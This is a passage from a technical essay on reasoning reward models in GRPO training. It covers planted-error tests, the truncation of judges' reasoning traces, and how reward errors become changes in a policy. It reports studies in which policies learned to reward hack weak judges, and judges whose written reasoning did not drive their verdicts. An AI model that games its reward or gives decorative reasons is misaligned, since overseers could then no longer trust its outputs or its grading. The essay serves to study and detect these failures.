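- **Three steps:** the response recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours. The reward model has to recognise that this corrects the whole deficit, recall that rapid correction is dangerous, and conclude that the recommendation is unsafe.

An error counts as detected if the reward model prefers the sound response in both presentation orders and its trace identifies the error. Without the trace requirement, lucky guesses would count. The test also needs pairs in which both responses are sound, to catch a model that reports errors in every response.

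With a criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq", the reward model would need only one comparison to catch the three-step error. Rubrics for this test should state only the requirement, such as "the first dose is safe", and leave the reasoning to the reward model.

The three-step error also requires medical knowledge that the others don't, so the reward model could miss it because it lacks that knowledge or because it doesn't reason far enough. To tell which, the developer can ask the model directly whether rapid correction of severe acidosis is dangerous. If it answers correctly but misses the error in a response, it has the knowledge and failed to apply it. Using errors from several subjects at each level also helps, because a single gap in the model's knowledge then affects the results less.

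No published study seems to have plotted detection against the number of steps, but two have tested parts of the idea. *C2-Faith* (2026) took mathematical solutions that people had checked step by step and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. Judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the kind of edit, and superficial similarity to the original didn't explain the differences. Each level should therefore contain a similar mix of kinds of edit.

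*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) instead varies the number of errors, inserting one, two, three or more wrong sentences into the reasoning that accompanies an answer. It also shows that the mere presence of reasoning can sway a judge. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of one set of answers without their reasoning and 93.6% with it, while its agreement with the correct labels fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The sound and faulty responses should therefore contain the same amount of reasoning.

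#### Is shorter reasoning just more efficient?

Shorter traces on deployed prompts may not be a fault. The reward model may have stopped restating the question, or learned which checks matter. Comparisons between styles of reasoning partly support this view. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, the broad reward model wrote more in use than the deep one (824 tokens versus 702) but was less accurate on questions with a correct answer.

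Suppose two reward models have identical results on rubric tasks but differ on deployed prompts. We can use planted errors to measure how deeply each model reasons.

| Invented result | Both models, rubric tasks | Model A, deployed prompts | Model B, deployed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median trace length | 800 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |
| One-step errors detected | 90% | 90% | 89% |
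| Two-step errors detected | 81% | 80% | 52% |
| Three-step errors detected | 73% | 72% | 21% |

Model A's traces are half as long on deployed prompts as on rubric tasks, but it finds almost as many errors, so forcing it to write more would waste computation. Model B writes as much as it does on rubric tasks but misses most of the errors that take three steps to find. Its traces might now be full of summaries and praise. A developer who looked only at length would try to repair Model A instead of Model B.

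The shape of the decline gives a further clue. If a model carried out each step with the same reliability, and the steps failed independently, then

detection of a k-step error = (reliability of one step)^k

On rubric tasks, 90% reliability per step predicts 0.9² = 81% on two-step errors and 0.9³ = 73% on three-step errors, which matches the table. On deployed prompts, Model B scores 89% on one-step errors, so the same formula predicts 79% and 70%. Its actual results are far lower, which suggests that it stops after the first step or two. If it had become less reliable at every step, it would also do badly on one-step errors. The formula is only a rough guide because real steps aren't equally hard or independent.

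The conclusion that detection holds also depends on sample size. With 200 pairs at each level, the one-point difference for Model A on three-step errors has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Model B's 52-point loss is clear, but ruling out a 5-point loss in Model A would take many more pairs.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A trace may contain all the right checks without influencing the verdict. You can test this by interrupting the reward model partway through its reasoning and making it answer immediately. If it gives the same verdict after the first sentence as after the whole trace, the rest of the trace probably didn't affect the verdict.

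Yu and colleagues used this method on small language models solving puzzles and other tasks with checkable answers. They cut each trace after every token and measured the probability of the answer that the model had finally given. Their measure is

causal importance = average over all cuts of D(probability after the cut, probability after the full trace)

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence or was hard to follow, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written reasoning there seems to have been largely decorative.

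A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to use. Another model reads the trace with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without, and the trace is sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It would be a weak test for reward models, because a trace that only praises response A makes the verdict obvious.

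The TRACE test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses the same kind of interruption to catch policies that exploit a loophole. It measures the expected reward at each cut, instead of the probability of an answer, and then takes the area under the curve. A policy that copies a hidden answer can earn the reward almost immediately, so its area is large. In one mathematics experiment, TRACE reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and is at most 1) close to 1.0, while a larger language model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7.

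TRACE was designed for policies, and reward models need some changes. The developer can measure how often the interrupted model gives its own eventual verdict, which requires no reference verdicts. In this invented example, the model answers after different fractions of its trace:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same verdict, rubric tasks | 50% | 56% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 0.73 |
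| Same verdict, deployed prompts | 90% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 0.95 |

On deployed prompts, the model's verdict is usually fixed before it writes anything. This could mean that it relies on a superficial cue, or that the pairs are easy. Repeating the test on the three-step planted errors helps distinguish these explanations, because an early verdict that is also wrong can't be explained by the pair being easy.

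It is also much easier to guess the better of two responses than the answer to a mathematics problem. In the TRACE experiments, policies trained on multiple-choice and similar closed-ended questions relied less on their written reasoning. High early agreement is therefore normal for a reward model that compares pairs, and the difference in area between the two settings is more informative than either area alone. A model that pads its output with three more paragraphs after reaching its verdict also has a larger area than one that stops there, even if both did the same amount of reasoning.

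Replacing part of the reasoning is more precise. The developer changes one finding in the trace, for example from "response C recommends 780 mEq" to "response C recommends 150 mEq", and lets the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same after a finding that should decide it is reversed, the verdict probably didn't depend on that finding. However, the model still has the responses in its context and may correct the false statement, so someone has to read the continuation to check whether that explains the unchanged verdict. Earlier studies altered policies' reasoning this way, and applying the method to reward models is a proposal.

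### Forcing more reasoning, or supplying a rubric

In the last test, the developer makes the reward model reason longer, either by setting a minimum length or by prompting it to continue checking whenever it would otherwise stop. In a separate run, the developer gives it a good rubric. If accuracy recovers with extra reasoning, that suggests the model was stopping too early, whereas recovery only with the rubric suggests it was missing criteria.

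Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared these two kinds of help using small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Their rubrics covered whole categories of question, not single prompts. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model on RewardBench were:

| Condition | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
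| No reasoning | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| No reasoning, with a rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning, no rubric | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning helped most where the judge had to work something out. The rubric helped most on safety, where the right verdict depends on a refusal policy that a model can't deduce from the prompt alone. The comparison doesn't include a judge with both reasoning and a rubric. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% accuracy on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so more reasoning can't make up for missing ability.

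*Multi-Crit* also found larger benefits from reasoning on questions with checkable answers. Its strictest score is the share of pairs on which a judge agrees with people on every criterion. On checkable questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.9% and the ordinary version scored 16.7%. On open-ended questions, the scores were 24.8% and 18.4%.

The benefit mostly disappeared in larger judges. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 4.0 points higher on checkable questions and 1.3 points lower on open-ended ones. A 38-billion-parameter model from another family, InternVL3.5, scored 3.2 points lower on checkable questions with reasoning on. The checkable set has only 126 pairs, so a change of 4 points is five pairs and could easily be chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may amplify a large judge's biases, but they didn't measure this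 directly. In the 4-billion-parameter text judge, reasoning reduced one bias. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse responses with extra words, the judge's verdicts were consistent 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without it.

Forcing a model to reason can also change its stated reasons without changing its verdict. Lai and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning and found that spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The count of checks is worth repeating on the longer traces, because the added text may only defend a verdict the model had already reached.

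The developer should force longer reasoning on rubric tasks as well. In the earlier worked example, accuracy was 88% on rubric tasks and 66% on deployed prompts without a rubric. Suppose longer reasoning raises these to 89% and 76% (invented figures). The gap shrinks from 22 points to 13, so stopping early could account for about 9 points of the original gap. If both accuracies had instead risen by 10 points, longer reasoning would be a useful general improvement, but stopping early would explain none of the gap.

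## How GRPO turns reward errors into policy changes

When a reward model skips a check, it affects the policy only through the incorrect reward it gives. The harm depends on the other responses in the group, because the same error in every reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. GRPO then divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can turn a very small difference into a large advantage.

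### Four ways an error can act

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the bicarbonate question. Two are sound and recommend about 150 mEq, and two are flawed and recommend 780 mEq. The table shows what GRPO does with correct rewards and with four kinds of wrong ones. All the rewards are invented.

| What the reward model does | Rewards (sound, sound, flawed, flawed) | Average advantage of flawed responses | Pressure on the flaw |
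| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grades correctly | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Scores everything 0.2 too high | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Misses the flaw | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the flaw and rewards a worked calculation | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Prefers the larger dose | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

The last column comes from a simplified model of training, in which each response's probability changes in proportion to that probability and to its advantage. If a share p of the responses has the flaw, then

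pressure on the flaw = p × (1 − p) × (average advantage of flawed responses − average advantage of sound ones)

Multiplying the pressure by the step size gives the change in p. A negative value means that the flaw becomes rarer.

The shared error in the second row has no effect. Halving every score would have none either, because the standard deviation would halve too.

If the reward model misses the flaw altogether, it gives responses with and without the flaw the same reward. Training then doesn't push the policy toward recommending 780 mEq, but it also doesn't correct the flaw as accurate rewards would have. If half the policy's responses had the flaw at the start of training, half may still have it at the end.

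Exact ties are rare because responses usually differ in something else that affects the reward. In the fourth row, the reward model gives an extra 0.1 for a worked calculation. Both flawed responses contain one, because responses get 780 mEq by working through the usual formula, but only one of the sound responses does. The flaw therefore becomes more common even though the reward model doesn't reward it directly. The sound response with a calculation gains just as much as the flawed ones, so the flaw would stop spreading once every response included a calculation, but by then more than half of them would have the flaw.

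In the last row, the reward model scores responses higher for the flaw itself, perhaps because 780 mEq matches the arithmetic. No harmless feature can take the flaw's place, and GRPO keeps making the flaw more common until nearly every response has it.

A real network can't adjust each response separately. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for GRPO-style training in which a response's probability also depends on the advantages of other responses, including responses to other prompts. A coupling term sets how much each advantage counts. A response that gives an unsafe dose can therefore become more common even if it earns the same reward as the alternatives on its own prompt, because an update on a different prompt rewarded a similar response.

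A developer can estimate how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from a flaw by labelling a sample of logged responses for that flaw and comparing the average advantages of those with and without it. The developer needs a reliable way to spot the flaw, but not a reference score for every response. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make traits more or less common.

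### Which criterion decides the comparison

With a rubric, the weights alone don't determine which errors matter most. A criterion that every response in the group meets adds the same amount to every reward and cancels. For a criterion of weight w that a share p of the group meets, the spread it adds to the rewards is

contrast = w × √(p × (1 − p))

Take the three criteria from the first bicarbonate example, with an invented group of 16 responses from a policy that has already improved.

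| Criterion | Weight | Responses that meet it | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 15 of 16 | 1.21 |
| Explains why only a partial correction is safe | 4 | 8 of 16 | 2.00 |

The explanation has the lowest weight but the most influence on the comparison. If the criteria vary independently, it accounts for 4.00 ÷ (4.00 + 1.46), or about 73%, of the variance in the rewards. A reward model that often credits missing explanations would now do more damage than one that misreads the formula, even though the formula has a higher weight. The criteria's relative influence will change again as the policy learns, so error rates for single criteria are most useful alongside each criterion's current contrast.

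A check also has zero contrast when the reward model stops making it. If the model no longer checks the dose and scores every response as safe, the advantages depend only on other differences between the responses. GRPO rescales those differences, however trivial they are.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight responses. Seven are sound and score 0.70, and one is flawed and scores 0.72. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is 0.0066, so the flawed response gets an advantage of

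(0.72 − 0.7025) ÷ 0.0066 ≈ 2.65

and each sound one gets −0.38. Had the flawed response scored 1.00, its advantage would still have been 2.65. The reason is that when one response in a group of n scores d more than all the others, it lies d × (n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is d × √(n − 1)/n. Dividing the first by the second leaves √(n − 1), which for eight responses is √7. The size of the lead, d, has disappeared.

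For comparison, response A in the first bicarbonate example was much better than the other three and got an advantage of +1.28. A meaningless lead of 0.02 can therefore produce twice as large an advantage as a real difference in safety.

Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which gives an advantage of 2.47 in this example. Many add a small constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the advantage only to 2.61. A constant of 0.01 would lower it to 1.05, while a response that scored 1.00 would still have an advantage of 2.40. The constant therefore reduces the effect of trivial differences only if it is about as large as those differences, and developers usually make it far smaller.

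GRPO's limit on the size of each update doesn't solve the problem either. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limit restricts how far a token's probability can move from its value when the policy wrote the response. At the start of an update, the probability hasn't moved, so the full advantage takes effect.

#### Rare successes

Wang, Basu and colleagues study rewards that are simply right or wrong. The advantages then depend only on how many responses fall on each side:

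advantage of a correct response = √(number wrong ÷ number correct)

advantage of a wrong response = −√(number correct ÷ number wrong)

In a group of 16, a lone correct response gets √15, or about 3.87. If half the group is correct, each correct response gets 1. On an open-ended mathematics problem this seems desirable, since a rare success probably comes from a rare piece of good reasoning. But a multiple-choice question with four options gives a policy that guesses a 25% chance of being right. The paper separates the two sources of success:

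chance of a correct answer = r + (1 − r) × g

where r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and g is the chance of hitting it some other way. If r is 10% and g is 25%, the policy is right 32.5% of the time, and reasoning accounts for less than a third of its successes. Lucky guesses get the same advantage as reasoned answers. The paper calls the part that comes from luck the spurious advantage.

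The paper also argues that the problem extends to ordinary mathematics data, because 56% of the problems in its training set have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. This seems overstated, since by the paper's own estimates random guesses would be right on only about 1.5% of the whole set.

The argument is stronger when the reward comes from a judge, because the judge may pass a flawed response by mistake, in addition to those that pass by luck. Suppose a judge passes 5% of the responses that should fail and makes no other mistakes. The advantages below are calculated from the formula, and the other figures are invented.

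| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses that deserve to pass | 5% | 80% |
| Responses the judge passes | 9.75% | 81% |
| Share of passes that are mistakes | 49% | 1% |
| Advantage of each passed response | +3.04 | +0.48 |

On the hard prompt, almost half of the responses that GRPO reinforces are bad, and it reinforces them strongly. The total effect of these mistakes, their frequency times their advantage, is about 30 times as large as on the easy prompt. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be about 23, because hard prompts produce more bad responses to misjudge and a pass there is further above the average. Deployed prompts without a rubric are likely to include many hard ones, so an error rate averaged over all prompts can make the reward model look safer to train with than it is.

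### When the errors are random

A reasoning reward model can give different scores to the same response on different runs, since its written reasoning varies. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of s, and the scores contain independent random noise with a standard deviation of n. The variance of the rewards is then s² + n², and

share of the reward variance due to noise = n² ÷ (s² + n²)

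If the reward model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, that noise accounts for 50% of the reward variance within a group when true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, 80% when it is 0.05, and 99% when it is 0.01. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are about the same size in all three cases.

The division scales the real differences and the noise within a group by the same factor, so it doesn't make the comparison within that group noisier. It does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. For example, the responses to one prompt might differ in true quality by 0.30 and the responses to another by only 0.01, again with noise of 0.10 in both.

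| | Real differences, no division | Noise, no division | Real differences, after division | Noise, after division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative prompt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Uninformative prompt | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Without the division, both prompts add the same amount of noise to the update. With it, the uninformative prompt adds about three times as much as the informative one.

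This probably gets worse during training. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which shrinks the real differences between them but may not shrink the reward model's noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how many of a policy's responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average fell from 5.28 to 2.08 after training with GRPO against a learned reward model. They didn't measure how the reward noise changed.

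#### Wrong signs

Noise can also make GRPO push in the wrong direction. Consider a response in a group of eight whose true quality is 0.10 above the group's average, with independent, normally distributed noise of 0.10 on every score. The group's mean includes the response's own score, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of

0.10 × √(1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.094

A response that is 0.10 better than the group average gets a negative advantage if noise lowers its reward by more than 0.10 relative to the group. GRPO would then make the response less likely. This happens about 14% of the time. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.05, the figure rises to about 30% for a response one standard deviation above average.

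Dropping the division would not help, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Larger groups would not help either. With 64 responses, the group's mean is more stable, but the response's own score is as noisy as before, and the chance of a wrong sign in the first case is about 16%. Averaging four independent gradings of each response halves the noise and reduces the chance of a wrong sign from 14% to 2% in the first case and from 30% to 14% in the second. The gradings must be independent, though, and several runs of one reward model will often repeat the same mistake.

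### When the errors are systematic

Random errors partly average out over many updates because they score a flawed style of answer too high in some comparisons and too low in others. A reward model that always scores the style slightly too high pushes the policy toward it every time. After N comparisons, a constant bias adds up to N times its size, while random noise typically adds up to only √N times its size.

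Suppose the bias is 0.02 and the noise is 0.10 in each comparison. After 25 comparisons, both have added up to about 0.5. After 2,500, the bias has added up to 50 and the noise to about 5. A bias too small to notice in any single group can therefore determine what the policy learns.

Random reward errors don't fully average out, because the policy changes during training. If early errors happen to favor one style of answer, the next groups contain more of that style, and the policy may stop producing the alternative before later errors can favor it. Noise also wastes updates, which slows training even when the errors balance.

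Noise in the reward can weaken a bias's effect on GRPO's updates. In the example of the eight responses, the flawed one had a lead of 0.02 and got an advantage of 2.65 because the other seven scores were identical. Adding random noise of 0.10 to all eight scores would make the standard deviation much larger and reduce the flawed response's average advantage to about 0.2. A reward model with very stable scores and a small, consistent preference for a flaw may therefore change the policy faster than a noisy one with the same preference. Making a reward model more consistent without making it more accurate could increase the effect of its biases on the policy.

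If the reward model makes fewer checks on deployed prompts than on rubric tasks, its errors there would be mostly systematic. A reward model that never checks whether a dose is safe misses every unsafe dose and relies on the same other cues each time. Grading the same responses several times reveals random noise but not these systematic errors, because the repeated scores agree. Detecting them requires reference verdicts or responses with deliberately planted errors.

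### Evidence from low-variance prompts

The calculations so far predict that GRPO will make sizeable updates on prompts whose responses get nearly equal rewards. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) measured this while training small language models on puzzles, navigation and mathematics. It sorted the prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. For each group, it measured how strongly each part of the training objective pushed the policy: the rewards, the penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the bonus for varied output.

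The push from the rewards increased with their variance, while the push from the extra terms stayed about the same. Even with variance near zero, the rewards still exerted a push that, according to the paper, carried almost no useful signal. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would produce this remaining push. The paper proves that the push shrinks with the standard deviation, but the proof uses advantages without the division. With the division, a group's mean squared advantage is 1 however small the variance, unless all the rewards are equal or the constant added to the standard deviation is large.

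The height of this floor is less certain, because the paper calls the remaining push substantial in one place and nearly vanishing in another. The rewards also came from task outcomes, such as whether a puzzle was solved, rather than from a reward model.

Prompts with little variance cause problems even without the division, because the extra terms make up most of the update. Wang, Gui and colleagues argue that these terms act the same way on every prompt, and so make the policy's reasoning less different from one problem to the next. The policy still varies its wording, but the wording has little to do with the question, which they call template collapse. They saw it with both PPO and GRPO.

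Their remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and train only on the highest, until these account for 90% of the total. With GRPO, this raised success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it on FrozenLake, a navigation game, from 70.9% to 67.9%. In another experiment, they trained on one quarter of the prompts at a time. Training on the quarter with the highest variance gave the best performance, and performance got steadily worse as the variance fell.

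High reward variance makes a prompt informative only if it reflects real differences between responses. In FrozenLake, filtering for high-variance prompts kept its advantage with up to half the moves random, but lost it at 80% to 100%. Grading noise would have a similar effect. If a reward model scored unfamiliar prompts erratically, the filter would select them as informative. To check for this, a developer could grade some responses twice and compare the variance between responses with the variance between repeated gradings of the same response.

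### Alternatives to the division

The simplest alternative is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this and uses the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage. It also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length. In the example of the eight responses, the flawed response gets an advantage of 0.0175 if it scores 0.72 and 0.2625 if it scores 1.00, so a larger lead in reward again produces a larger advantage.

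Li and colleagues also dropped the division when they trained policies against a reward model that outputs a score, because they thought it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards" (rewards that can take many values). Their 8-billion-parameter policy won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, against 48.7% for one trained with standard GRPO. But their method also multiplied each reward by a measure of how different the response was from the rest of its group, so the gain can't be credited to dropping the division.

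When rewards are reliable, the division seems harmless or even useful. The table compares the two methods in two studies where a program or a game supplied the rewards. The first four rows come from Wang, Gui and colleagues and the last from Wang, Basu and colleagues.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
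| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Average of eight mathematics tests | 34.24% | 34.23% |

FrozenLake is the only task with a large difference. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so early successes may be rare, and the division would then give them extra weight. This is only a plausible explanation, since Countdown also gives mostly all-or-nothing rewards and shows no such effect. The table does show that removing the division has its own risk.

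GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, which helps the policy learn from them. It can't distinguish real successes from failures that the reward model mistakenly scores as successes, so when these errors are rare, the extra weight helps the policy learn from them too.

#### Scaling over the whole batch

Another option is to subtract each group's mean, then divide by the standard deviation of the resulting values across the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains two groups of eight responses. The top response scores 0.72 in one group and 1.00 in the other, and all the others score 0.70. The two top responses get advantages of about 0.25 and 3.73. This method keeps the overall size of the update steady, and the larger lead counts 15 times as much as the smaller one.

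Batch scaling makes small reward errors less harmful and large ones more harmful. Standard GRPO gives every group about the same total influence, which limits the damage from a single bad verdict. With batch scaling, or with no division at all, a reward model that wrongly gives a flawed response 1.00 when the others score 0.10 can dominate the update. Batch scaling therefore suits a reward model whose mistakes are mostly small, while standard GRPO is safer when errors are rare but large. REINFORCE++, which scales over the batch, scored 34.22% on the same eight mathematics tests, almost identical to GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but those tests had no judge errors, so the result doesn't show how batch scaling handles them.

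#### Ignoring how rare success is

Wang, Basu and colleagues propose SignBalance for right-or-wrong rewards. Every correct response gets the same advantage, c, however many there are, and every wrong one gets −c × (number correct ÷ number wrong), so the group's advantages still sum to zero. This removes an imbalance in standard GRPO, where a lone correct response among 16 gets nearly four times the advantage of a correct response in an evenly split group.

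SignBalance averaged 36.61% on the eight tests. Averaging the separate scores gives 43.1% for SignBalance and 38.5% for GRPO on the four tests with a limited set of answers, but nearly equal results on the four open-ended tests (30.1% and 30.0%). We would expect this pattern from the argument about guessing. The evidence is thin, though, because the policy had only half a billion parameters and some of the tests are small. On the AMC competition problems, the improvement from 6.02% to 10.84% represents four more correct answers out of 83. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, averaged 36.27% without SignBalance's change.

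#### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer has measured the reward model's errors on a criterion, it is tempting to correct the rewards for them. Let f be the false-positive rate and g the false-negative rate, and let the mark be 1 if the reward model says the criterion is met and 0 if not. Then

corrected mark = (mark − f) ÷ (1 − f − g)

is right on average, equalling 1 for responses that meet the criterion and 0 for those that don't. With the rates from the earlier example, f = 15% and g = 10%, a mark of 1 becomes 1.13 and a mark of 0 becomes −0.20.

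With a single criterion, standard GRPO undoes this correction. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale, so the advantages are the same as before. The correction makes a difference only without the division, or when the reward combines several criteria. With several criteria, it increases the weight of those that the reward model grades worst, by a third in this example. This makes their average effect right but the rewards noisier.

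The correction also assumes that error rates are the same for every response. A reward model that always misses one kind of flaw breaks this assumption, and so does a policy that learns to write responses that the reward model misjudges. In both cases, the corrected rewards still favour the flaw.

### What a different optimiser would change

Some of these problems are specific to GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives uninformative prompts as much influence as informative ones, and it also causes GRPO's all-or-nothing treatment of small leads. Other problems occur in any method that learns by comparing responses. Best-of-n selection, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, would also choose a response scored 0.72 over one scored 0.70 every time, even though it doesn't use the standard deviation.

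Systematic preferences in the reward model are a problem for every optimiser, because optimisers are designed to raise the reward. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model trained on reversed preferences ruined a policy trained with PPO. A different optimiser might have reached the same bad policy more slowly.

The optimiser also cannot correct for flaws that the reward model misses. If a sound response and a dangerous one get the same score and nothing else separates them, the difference between their scores stays zero under any scaling. The reward model would have to make the check it skipped, or the developer would have to supply the information another way.

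## What happened when policies were trained against model judges

If a policy learns its judge's consistent errors, its scores from that judge should keep rising while its scores from a more reliable grader stay flat or fall. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 design but used reasoning language models as judges.

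Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO on the small judges' scores, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge graded each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts at intervals during training.

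The policies and the judges were trained on non-overlapping sets of prompts from the same collection. The judges had therefore been trained on similar kinds of prompts to the ones the policies saw, and during a run, mainly the responses changed.

Some judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score, which is called distillation. They then went through GRPO themselves, with the reward

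judge's reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81

so a judge that gave 4 where the reference gave 7 earned 1 − 9/81 ≈ 0.89. An invalid score earned −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly, so they owed most of their skill to imitation.

### Judges that scored immediately

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, whatever the judge's size. Most of these policies reached the training judge's top score of 9, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference score peaked higher and fell later.

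A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't help. The team tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, when training the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge, and saw similar hacking each time.

### Judges that reasoned first

When policies were trained against distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their reference scores kept rising, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge caused less severe hacking than its non-reasoning counterpart, but policies trained against it still got worse as training continued.

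The team also varied how much the judges reasoned. They ran the reference judge at low, medium and high effort and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the resulting traces. The trained judges' own traces averaged 43 tokens (a sentence or two), 200 tokens and 982 tokens, respectively.

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and hacked more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those trained with the high-effort judge.

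This is the closest published experiment to the suspected fault, because it links shallower reasoning in a judge to a worse policy. But the link is hard to interpret because the low-effort judge also trained on fewer examples (125,000, about a quarter fewer than the others) and was the least accurate of the three. It had also learned to reason briefly everywhere, whereas the suspected fault is that a reward model reasons well on rubric tasks but only briefly on deployed prompts.

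### Why agreement was a poor guide

Two other variations are relevant to that fault. In one, the team trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without the reference judge's reasoning. In the other, the reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a non-reasoning judge received these rubrics both during its own training and while scoring the policy.

The table shows the judges' agreement with the reference and what happened to the policies trained against them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

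| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell in the end |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, distilled at low effort | 79.88 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
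| 8B, distilled at medium effort | 85.99 | Better than at low effort, worse than at high |
| 4B, distilled at high effort | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled at high effort | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

The two 4B judges' rates of agreement with the reference judge differ by less than one point, but the reference judge rated policies trained against one of them highly, while policies trained against the other learned to hack the reward. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge more often than the distilled 4B judge did, but policies trained against it got much lower reference scores.

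One reason is probably that the team measured agreement on the 738 test examples, which came from the same source as the judges' training data and contained responses written by other language models. A judge can be right about nearly all such responses and still overrate a kind that appears rarely or never among them. If a policy produces that kind, GRPO can make it common even when the judge scores it only slightly higher than other responses.

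#### Rubrics did not prevent hacking

Rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. After the judge was trained, rubrics added about two points. The trained judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still hacked the reward.

This result casts doubt on the obvious repair, which is to write good rubrics for deployed prompts. In the invented example with a 22-point gap, that repair would recover 18 points of accuracy. Here the judge had a rubric for every prompt, in training and in use, but the rubrics didn't protect it once the policy began to adapt. However, a model wrote these rubrics from the prompts alone, and generated rubrics have done much worse than expert ones in other studies. The team also didn't combine rubrics with a reasoning judge, the case a developer would most want to know about.

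#### Reinforcement learning was not enough

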